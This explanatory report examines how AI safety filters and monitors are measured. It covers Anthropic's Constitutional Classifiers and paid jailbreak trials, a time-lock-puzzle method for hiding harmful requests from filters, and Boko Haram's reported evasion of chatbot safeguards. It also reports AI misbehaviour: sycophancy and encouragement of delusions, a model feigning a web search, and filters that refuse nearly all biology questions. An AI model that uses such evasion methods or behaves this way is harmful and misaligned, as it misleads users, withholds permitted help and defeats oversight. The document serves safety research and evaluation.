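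Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. This rate of 10 per 100,000 is close to the 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 that OpenAI estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag 95 harmful answers and about 5,000 harmless ones.

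| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless answers | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

The classifier misses only 5 harmful answers, but if the company blocks everything the classifier flags, it blocks more than 50 legitimate answers for each harmful one.

The same classifier would do much better where harmful material is more common. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that researchers, labelling by hand, judged 2.7% of a random selection of Bluesky posts to be unsafe. At that rate, the classifier would catch 25,650 of the 27,000 unsafe posts in a million and raise about 4,900 false alarms, so 84% of its flags would be correct. Error rates are therefore of little use for judging a classifier's effect on users unless the share of harmful material is also known.

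Developers can reduce false alarms by sending flagged answers to a slower, better classifier. In the chatbot example, suppose this second classifier clears 90% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the flagged harmful answers. About 500 false alarms remain, but missed harmful answers rise from 5 to about 10.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of a system built to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) say they worry most about these jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable help with nearly all of them. Their system is meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the model's answer.

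Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) trains classifiers using a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what is not. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The developers translate and paraphrase these and imitate known jailbreaks to add variety, then train the classifiers on the result together with ordinary harmless text. To cover a new threat, they edit the rules and generate new examples. The rules about allowed content matter as much as the prohibitions, because they limit how much harmless chemistry the classifiers block.

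The output classifier works while the answer is still appearing on the screen. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as an estimate passes the threshold. In effect, the score of an answer is the highest estimate so far:

score after n tokens = max(estimate 1, estimate 2, …, estimate n)

A classifier that checks an answer as it is generated stops a harmful answer early, but one mistaken estimate is enough to cut off a harmless one, and such mistakes are more likely in long answers. It also cannot take back text the user has already seen.

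Anthropic first tested a strict prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It and HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to find security flaws, invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 4,720 hours of work, they submitted 113 jailbreak reports. None got all ten answers, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine got more than six. The number of successful reports ranged from four for the hardest question to more than 30 for the easiest. Sharma and colleagues think that many of the best results exploited weaknesses in the automated grading more than weaknesses in the classifiers.

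One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the team traced it to a software fault that let the system deliver up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a harmful answer. The bigger problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which made it unusable as a product.

The team then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and many more categories of allowed content. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits. Claude gave harmful answers to 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too small to distinguish from chance. They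 also increased computation by 23.7%. Refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions.

The 86% covers only attempts that had worked on a model without safety training, so it does not measure how often Claude failed in general. On a sample of prompts from the HackerOne programme, a Claude model with safety training but no classifiers gave harmful answers to about 14%. Adding the prototype's input classifier lowered this to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The classifiers helped greatly in both tests, but the absolute rates depended on the prompts.

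In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the system for a week. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, trying to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. By the end, four participants had done so, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

Anthropic points out that the trial was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real product, it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. But a real attacker can take longer than a week. The 4.4% figure came from a fixed set of attempts, so it doesn't measure how often attackers succeed when they can learn from each failure and try something else, as the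 trial's participants could.

### Checking the request and the answer together

Further testing showed that the design could miss answers that look harmless until someone reads them together with the request, because one classifier judged only the request and the other judged only the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer in the context of the whole conversation. Attacks on the old weakness also made the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of advanced science from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap worried the team because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

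The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair, so the team added a lightweight first stage to decide which conversations the classifier should check. In the final system, this stage is a linear probe, a simple detector that uses the thousands of internal numbers the main model produces for every token it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Because the model has to compute these numbers anyway, the probe adds very little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

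If the probe's score is high, the system sends the conversation to the exchange classifier and combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either alone. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

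The team paid people to attack each version. It counted a vulnerability as high-risk if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
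| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses less computing, but it is uncertain whether it is more secure than the intermediate versions. If it were as vulnerable as the exchange classifier alone, the testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and rewards as testing went on.

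The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%. In the table, however, the old design's rate is 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

Attackers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. That is encouraging, but the version with a small classifier as its first stage had also survived its paid testing, and experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it with considerable effort and automated tools.

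OpenAI's activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra also rely on the model's internal activity. They pause an answer while a separate check runs, and OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ. On a deliberately difficult set of cases, OpenAI's whole monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology but only 80.6% of those in cybersecurity. In biology, the rate was 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for answers, so checking both catches some cases that either check alone would miss.

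The monitor missed about one in 20 difficult cases in biology and one in five in cybersecurity. Users may get harmful answers less often than this, because the model can still refuse a request that the monitor misses. The misses matter most when a jailbreak has already overcome the model's own training.

### Different filters, different gaps

A business that builds a chatbot can use a ready-made moderation model instead of training its own, but the model it chooses affects which harms get through. *GuardSet-X* (2025) tested 19 such models and found that each was strong in some areas and weak in others, so a filter that works well in one area may miss much of the harm in another.

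Some of these gaps exist because a filter's policy leaves out some types of harm. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, covers only four types, and *Safety-Flag* reports that ShieldGemma misses most of the harmful examples in the broader BeaverTails dataset. A business could install ShieldGemma, find that it works as advertised, and still have no protection against other types of harm.

Combining several filters closes some gaps but adds false alarms. If ten filters each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless answers, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag about 4.9% (1 − 0.995¹⁰). In the example of a million answers, false alarms would rise from about 5,000 to about 49,000.

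A high safety score does not prove that a filter is good, because a filter can get one by blocking indiscriminately. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for filters that handle several kinds of media, therefore also measures usefulness and reliability. OmniGuard-7B, a model trained specifically for moderation, scored 86.0 overall but only 67.1 on safety, while the general-purpose Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 87.2 on safety.

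Larger models generally did better on this benchmark, with overall scores from 32.3 for a model with 3 billion parameters to 91.9 for one with 311 billion. Anthropic's classifiers also improved with size. But a filter has to check far more text than it blocks, so a developer who uses a very large one pays to run it on every harmless conversation.

### A limit from cryptography

Developers want filters that use little compute. Starting from this constraint, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some models cannot be filtered reliably. They consider a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. A filter as powerful as the model would be pointless, they argue, because the developer could use it in the model's place and would then have to make it safe too. The filter must also let ordinary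 prompts through, so it cannot block everything.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time. In the classic version, solving the puzzle means squaring a number x again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N, the product of two large primes. After t squarings, the result is

x^(2^t) mod N

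The puzzle's maker knows the two primes and can use them to calculate the answer quickly. Cryptographers assume that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring uses the result of the previous one.

Suppose an attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter does not, then encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model solves the puzzle and answers the request, but the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. Ball and colleagues prove that for any large enough supply of innocent prompts, there is a model that an attacker can exploit in this way. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the result holds even for much more powerful filters.

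They also prove a result about output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain customers. They note that building an output filter is trivial if harmful answers are easy to recognise.

These theorems show that filtering fails for some possible models, but not that it fails for Claude or ChatGPT. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof behaves in a contrived way, since it has to look for a hidden puzzle and solve it. But they argue that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have later caused real damage, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The theorems rule out a guarantee that would cover every model, but give no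 estimate of how often a real filter misses something.

The results also assume that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings, but linear probes and OpenAI's activation classifiers do. If a model solved a puzzle that hid a harmful request, such a detector might find the request in the model's internal activity, although the proofs do not establish this. An ordinary output filter might also block the answer if it were plainly harmful.

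### The cost to legitimate users

Filters mainly refuse people whose legitimate work resembles what the filters are meant to detect. For example, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had classifiers that flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. But Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing company Vals AI, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

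Both figures can be right. Suppose 4% of sessions concern biology or cybersecurity and the classifiers flag every one. Then 96% of sessions run normally, but a biologist can hardly use the model for work. Other testers got figures in between because their questions covered a different mix of subjects. In tests by Artificial Analysis, which compares models, about 8% of Fable 5's tasks were handed over to Opus 4.8, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long, complex tasks, the figure was about 35%.

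Averages can hide the effect of refusals almost completely. When Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers instead of letting Opus 4.8 take over, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved the model from second place to 94th.

These are exam questions, so blocking them protects almost nobody. A filter that stops nearly every biology question selects by subject rather than by danger, which is the same kind of mistake a word list makes. Anthropic may have accepted this deliberately, because a developer that fears missing one answer about weapons more than it fears thousands of needless refusals will set a very low threshold for blocking.

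A false alarm does less harm if another model answers instead. OpenAI offers something similar for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI admits that the safeguards can get in the way of legitimate users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Users may still get a worse answer. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over, though the two groups of tasks may not have been equally difficult.

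Users can allow for such limits only if they know about them. At launch, Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard that made its answers less useful when someone asked for help developing advanced language models. Interconnects objected that people cannot trust a model that becomes less capable without telling them. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced the hidden safeguard with a classifier like those it used for the other subjects.

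## What has happened when models were opened to the public?

Developers test their models and filters before release, yet users often find failures within days. This is partly because the public tries far more prompts than testers can, but the best-known public failures also had other causes.

### Why release finds what tests miss

Suppose a failure has probability p of occurring in any one conversation, and that conversations are independent of one another. The chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

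1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in each conversation, a team that runs 1,000 test conversations has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. The team would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance. A million conversations with the public would produce the failure ten times on average, and almost certainly at least once.

A team that sees no failures in 1,000 random conversations can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A product that handles ten million conversations a day could still have up to 30,000 failures a day.

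A failure that is rare overall may be common in one kind of conversation. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is in a particular regional dialect, and the model fails in a tenth of those. The overall rate is again 1 in 100,000, but a tester who held 50 conversations in that dialect would have a 99.5% chance of finding the problem. It is hard for testers to know where to look, but the public finds such problems without having to guess, because people try many things that no test plan includes.

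The formula treats p as fixed and conversations as independent. Neither assumption holds for long after a release, because developers change the product and users copy one another's successful prompts.

### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT appeared. The paper *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes its safeguards. A classifier and a blocklist each checked the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If either one flagged a message or reply, the bot changed the subject. The bot also had fixed replies for self-harm and for medical topics such as covid. Users could mark a bad reply with a thumbs-down and choose a reason, such as "Rude / Inappropriate".

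The bot soon told users that Donald Trump was still president and repeated antisemitic stereotypes, according to Information Age's *Meta director calls new chatbot painful*. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, agreed that the offensive replies were painful to see but argued that researchers needed public demos to build robust systems. Meta kept the bot online. The company had required users to acknowledge that the bot might make untrue or offensive statements, and to agree not to provoke offensive ones.

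Pineau also published figures in an update to Meta AI's announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. These rates came from feedback that a quarter of participants gave on 260,000 messages, so users flagged fewer than 300 messages as inappropriate.

Users flag only the messages they notice, dislike and take the trouble to report. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, checked the flags by having paid raters judge a sample of messages from 227,637 conversations held in the first three and a half months. Three raters judged each message, and the majority decided. The researchers called a conversation adversarial if the bot's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise, though they admit that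 this cutoff is fairly arbitrary.

| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| Bot messages that users flagged as inappropriate | 0.099% | 0.104% |
| Bot messages that raters judged inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |

Across all conversations, the raters judged 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, about 11 times the share that users flagged. The raters found inappropriate messages four times as often in adversarial conversations as in the others, but users flagged messages at almost the same rate in both groups, since people trying to elicit offensive messages have little reason to flag them.

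Of the messages that users had marked inappropriate, the raters called 45.8% good. If just over half of the flags were justified, users reported at most about one in 20 of the messages that the raters would have called inappropriate. The raters' judgement of what is offensive is not definitive, but it covers messages that nobody reported.

Adversarial conversations were about a quarter of the total and contained roughly 60% of the bot's inappropriate messages. The rest appeared in conversations with people who were chatting more or less normally. The bot sent about 12 messages in a standard conversation, and 0.59% of those messages were inappropriate. If the failures were independent, around 7% of standard conversations would have included at least one inappropriate message.

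These failures were common enough to find in laboratory testing before a public release. At 1.1% per message, a tester who read 300 typical messages would have had about a 96% chance of seeing at least one. Meta's warning to users shows that it already knew BlenderBot 3 could be offensive.

The release did provide a record of how people actually talk to a chatbot. Meta had trained the safety classifier on text from paid workers and Wikipedia discussions. On four test sets of that kind, it scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of unsafe messages it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. On messages from real users, it scored 51. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the classifier had been running during the demo, so any unsafe reply in the data was one it had already missed. After the team retrained it with examples from the demo, its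 score on real users' messages rose to 98, but its score on one of the older tests fell from 86 to 79.

The team also used the data to train the chatbot, and first tried several methods on a small version with 3 billion parameters. Training this version to give replies that people would rate as good lowered its share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations from 64.2% to 59.8%. Adding training examples in which the bot declined a sensitive topic, along with examples that discouraged it from declining harmless ones, raised the share to 99.6%.

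### Galactica

Three months later, Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers and other technical text, with a public demo. Meta promoted it as a tool for summarising research, solving equations and writing encyclopedia articles. Meta took the demo down on 17 November 2022, after three days.

Scientists found that the model wrote confident, fluent but false text about their own fields. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reports that some of the model's citations attributed nonexistent papers to real researchers. Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found the answers wrong or biased in every case he tried. In The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, two academics found that it used the right vocabulary but mixed up the details of related algorithms,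 which a reader would notice only if they already knew the subject.

The demo did appear to filter queries by topic, like the blocklists in the previous section. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". But no list of topics can separate true statements from false ones, and the demo still invented references on the subjects it allowed.

Meta had tested Galactica for toxicity and truthfulness, and it had done better than its rivals on both. *Galactica* (2022) describes a toxicity test in which the model continued 5,000 of the openings in *RealToxicityPrompts*, writing only 20 tokens, or about a sentence, for each. The truthfulness test used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model chose from a list of answers instead of writing its own. The largest version of Galactica got 26% right, compared with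 21% for OPT, Meta's general-purpose model of similar size.

More tests of these kinds would not have revealed an invented paper, because neither included a request for one. If Black's experience was typical, invented papers were so common in answers to expert questions that five attempts would have exposed the problem. The low absolute score on TruthfulQA was a warning, and the paper states that developers need a way to check that a model's text is factual before they build products on it.

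Pineau gave her account a year later, in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). She argued that the gap was too wide between the research project Meta had intended and the product the public had expected. Meta withdrew the demo so that it would not mislead people into relying on it. She also maintained that Galactica's output contained less invented material than that of other models of the time because of its scientific training. The TruthfulQA result fits her claim but supports it only weakly, since picking an answer from a list is a different task from writing a literature review.

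The reception of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two weeks after the Galactica demo closed, supports her point about expectations. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that ChatGPT also produced plausible falsehoods, yet it had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. The strength of a public reaction is therefore a poor measure of how often a model is wrong. Meta had invited scientists to use Galactica for scientific writing, where invented references are especially damaging, and the people who tried it were experts who could recognise them.

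### The DEF CON challenge

In August 2023, the organisers of a contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, asked the public to look for failures in models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reproduces the organisers' summary, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations in two and a half days. Participants averaged about eight conversations each, and conversations averaged nine or ten messages, based on the message total in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

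The contest set 21 challenges, which the organisers grouped under factual errors, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, a summary of the initial data, lists one that involved getting a model to claim a qualification it could not have, such as a therapist's licence. A model's false claim about itself and its dangerous help to a user would both count as successes, although the harm is very different.

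The safeguards also varied, since some developers supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection. The published conversations do not identify the developer. A single success rate for the event could not measure how likely a given product was to fail, because it would average results from models and complete systems, over challenges of unequal difficulty, for participants who were trying to win.

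The organisers found that the successful conversations were hard to distinguish from normal chatbot use. People often mention their preferences or personal circumstances when they ask for help, and a model may then give the answer they seem to want instead of the correct one, so users can elicit false answers without bad intent. The organisers also found that the models usually matched a user's hostility without escalating it, and in a few cases calmed things down. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with BlenderBot 3, which misbehaved more often with hostile users but was still much less offensive than they were.

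Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the report, argues in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* that public events bring in a wider range of perspectives than a typical professional team. The dialect example illustrates this. A more varied group of testers is more likely to include someone who thinks of the kind of conversation that exposes a failure, and may be more useful than a larger group of similar people.

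Later events have been more controlled. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a pilot by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in which 457 adults living in the United States tried to make three models break their rules. An exercise in Singapore tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Such exercises are easier to interpret because they have fewer models and a defined set of participants. But the participants are still looking for failures, so the results belong with those for attackers rather than ordinary use.

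### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly replies to users of the social network X who tag its account. On 8 July 2025 it posted a series of antisemitic replies in which it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind hatred of white people. xAI deleted posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it. It also removed a line from the system prompt that told Grok not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims.

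xAI published an apology and a fuller explanation on 12 July. It blamed an update to the software that prepared instructions for the bot, and stated that the underlying language model was not at fault. The update had brought back old instructions, which told Grok to be unafraid of offending people who were politically correct and to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these instructions made Grok repeat extremist views from users' posts when it should have declined to answer. They were active for 16 hours. xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

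The explanation is plausible. The system prompt strongly influences a model, and an instruction to match the tone of a thread will produce hateful replies in a hateful thread. The episode also started and ended suddenly, which fits a change in the software better than a long-standing flaw in the model. But the account comes from the company responsible, and the model was still partly at fault, because one with robust training against hateful content would have refused to praise Hitler whatever tone it was told to use. Musk said at the time that Grok had been too eager to please its users.

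Earlier tests could not have caught this failure, because xAI introduced it after they ended. Even a million safe conversations under one system prompt do not show that a model will be safe under another. The failures were also not independent, since a single faulty update affected every reply for 16 hours, and users who saw one offensive post had an incentive to ask for more. xAI could have found the problem by running a few hundred hostile threads through the complete product before releasing the update. A similar failure had occurred less than two months before, when Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt.

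xAI's explanation gave the duration of the fault but no count of Grok's replies during those hours, or of how many were hateful. Screenshots established beyond doubt that the failure had happened, and they spread widely because the replies were public. They could not show whether it affected one reply in ten or one in 10,000.

### Use by Boko Haram

People who use a chatbot to plan violence don't want others to see its replies, unlike most people who post offensive ones. Evidence about this use therefore has to come from sources other than public posts.

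In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a report on how Boko Haram, the jihadist group based in Nigeria, uses AI. The title quotes a former commander. According to Mohammed (2026), in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, the report draws mainly on 57 interviews with 27 former members, including mid-level commanders and technical specialists. The group used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and both of its factions had set up units for AI, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

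The former members told Juelich that they had used chatbots to plan attacks, fix weapons and design explosive devices, and that they had got past some of the safeguards. For example, they asked a chatbot how to cross the defensive trenches around military bases, ADF Magazine reports. Crossing a ditch is also an ordinary engineering problem, so chatbots may have given some of the help without any safeguard failing. The group has so far used AI for conventional weapons, although some interviewees were open to weapons that could cause mass casualties, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

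This is better evidence than a rumour or a single arrest because several people with technical roles described similar uses. Juelich has studied the group for almost a decade, and she explains in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk about the subject takes a lot of trust.

The interviews are recollections, so they cannot establish what a chatbot wrote, whether it was correct, or whether the group could have found the same information in a manual. Former fighters may exaggerate their sophistication or play down their own part. They were last involved with the groups in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, and Juelich interviewed them in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Their experience is therefore of models at least two years old, and the interviews do not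 support headlines about what the group does now. The interviews also cannot show how often chatbots refused, because the 27 people were chosen for their knowledge of the group and may remember a helpful answer but forget the refusals before it.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged users to harm themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds the allegation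 that it helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, and private plaintiffs have filed dozens.

OpenAI replied that its protections for different age groups were among the best in the industry and that many other AI products lacked them. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and versions of its models suited to younger users. In August it had introduced a set of features called ChatGPT for Teens. It conceded that "no system can be perfect" and offered to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

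No court has ruled on these claims. Part of the states' account is plausible, because preference tuning rewards answers that people like, and people often like agreement. The organisers at DEF CON saw models agree with users who were wrong. But a known weakness in a type of model does not prove that the weakness caused a particular injury, and someone in a crisis may have been in danger before opening the app.

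The harms alleged also differ from those in the other episodes. Unlike a slur, which is visible in one message, a delusion may grow over weeks of conversation in which each reply looks merely supportive. A filter that judges single replies could pass them all, and the user may never think to report a chatbot that seems kind. Some of these cases become known only when a family later reads the chat history.

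The states are suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws, arguing that it misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks. A court could rule for them whether such harm was common or very rare, so a victory would not show how often it occurs. Tests with simulated teenagers are better suited to measuring how often a chatbot responds badly, because the researchers know how many conversations they started.

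### From reports to a rate

The number of failures that become public depends on three quantities:

public reports = conversations × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations in a month and 50 alarming screenshots appear online. If people publicise one failure in 20, the failure rate is one in a million conversations. If they publicise one in 10,000, the rate is one in 2,000. The same 50 screenshots are therefore consistent with failure rates that differ by a factor of 500.

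BlenderBot 3 is unusual because the share of its failures that users reported can be estimated, at no more than about one in 20. That figure does not apply to other products, because BlenderBot 3 users had a feedback button beside every message and knew they were taking part in research. Somebody who uses ChatGPT to write a cover letter may just close the window after an odd reply. False statements probably go unreported even more often than offensive ones, since a user who believes a false statement has no reason to report it.

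The share of failures that people report also changes over time. After a scandal, more people look for failures and journalists are more willing to write about them, so reports can increase even if the model stays the same or improves. Reports can also increase because the model has more users. They may stop because the developer fixed the fault or because the public lost interest.

One verified transcript of a failure is still enough to refute a claim that a product never does something, and it can give a developer the exact case to fix. Estimating how often failures happen requires a known number of conversations and a sample chosen without regard to whether anything went wrong. Xu and colleagues had both because Meta had kept the conversations of users who agreed to share them. Estimates from real chat logs rely on the same kind of records.

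## How often do harmful outputs occur in ordinary use?

In June 2026, OpenAI published deployment simulation, a method that uses its stored conversations to estimate, before release, how often a new model will break the company's rules. When OpenAI checked its forecasts for GPT-5.4 against real traffic, it found between about 4 and 110 violations per 100,000 replies, depending on the type of content. Most forecasts were close to the real rates, but a few were several times too low.

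### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a five-step method in which a new model answers messages that people have already sent to an older one.

The team first picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, such as a request for a rude note to leave on a neighbour's car, and keeps each conversation up to that message. It then replaces the old model's answer with one from the new model. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and then an automated judge checks each answer against fixed descriptions of known misbehaviour. If the judge finds harassment in 20 of 200,000 answers, the team forecasts a rate of 10 per 100,000. After the release, the team runs the same judge on the new model's answers in actual use and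 compares the observed rate with the forecast.

Because the team picks messages at random, homework and recipes make up the same share of the sample as of the traffic it came from. The result therefore estimates how often harmful outputs occur in that traffic, which a score on a benchmark of challenging prompts does not. The conversations also look real to a model, which might behave better if it detected a test.

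The new model writes only one answer in each simulated conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If the old model refused the user's first request, that refusal stays in the conversation, even if the new model would have complied and the conversation would have gone differently. In early experiments, the team simulated several turns, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

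The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 served only as the starting point for forecasts of the three later releases. The team tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of users, such as hate, help with violence and encouragement of delusions. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as lying about a tool's results.

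Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but finalized them before looking at the real rates. This is weaker than a forecast made entirely before release, but it prevented the team from adjusting the method to fit those rates. They later corrected two errors in their comparison figures, and both corrections made the simulation look less impressive.

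### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. In the detailed results for GPT-5.4, the median error across 20 forecasts also works out to a factor of about 1.5.

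Fifteen of those forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate, but the other five were all too low, so a forecast is not a safe upper limit. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. This behaviour is fairly harmless, but the forecasts were also too low for replies that encourage emotional dependence (10.6 forecast, 32.1 found) and for extremist content (1.3 forecast, 4.6 found).

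The team also measured how often the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The headline result of 92%, or 12 of 13 cases, covers only harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's challenging-prompt benchmark was right in 7 of the same 13 cases. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the benchmark 9 times, little better than chance. Nobody knows before a release which changes will be large, so any single prediction is less reliable than the 92% suggests.

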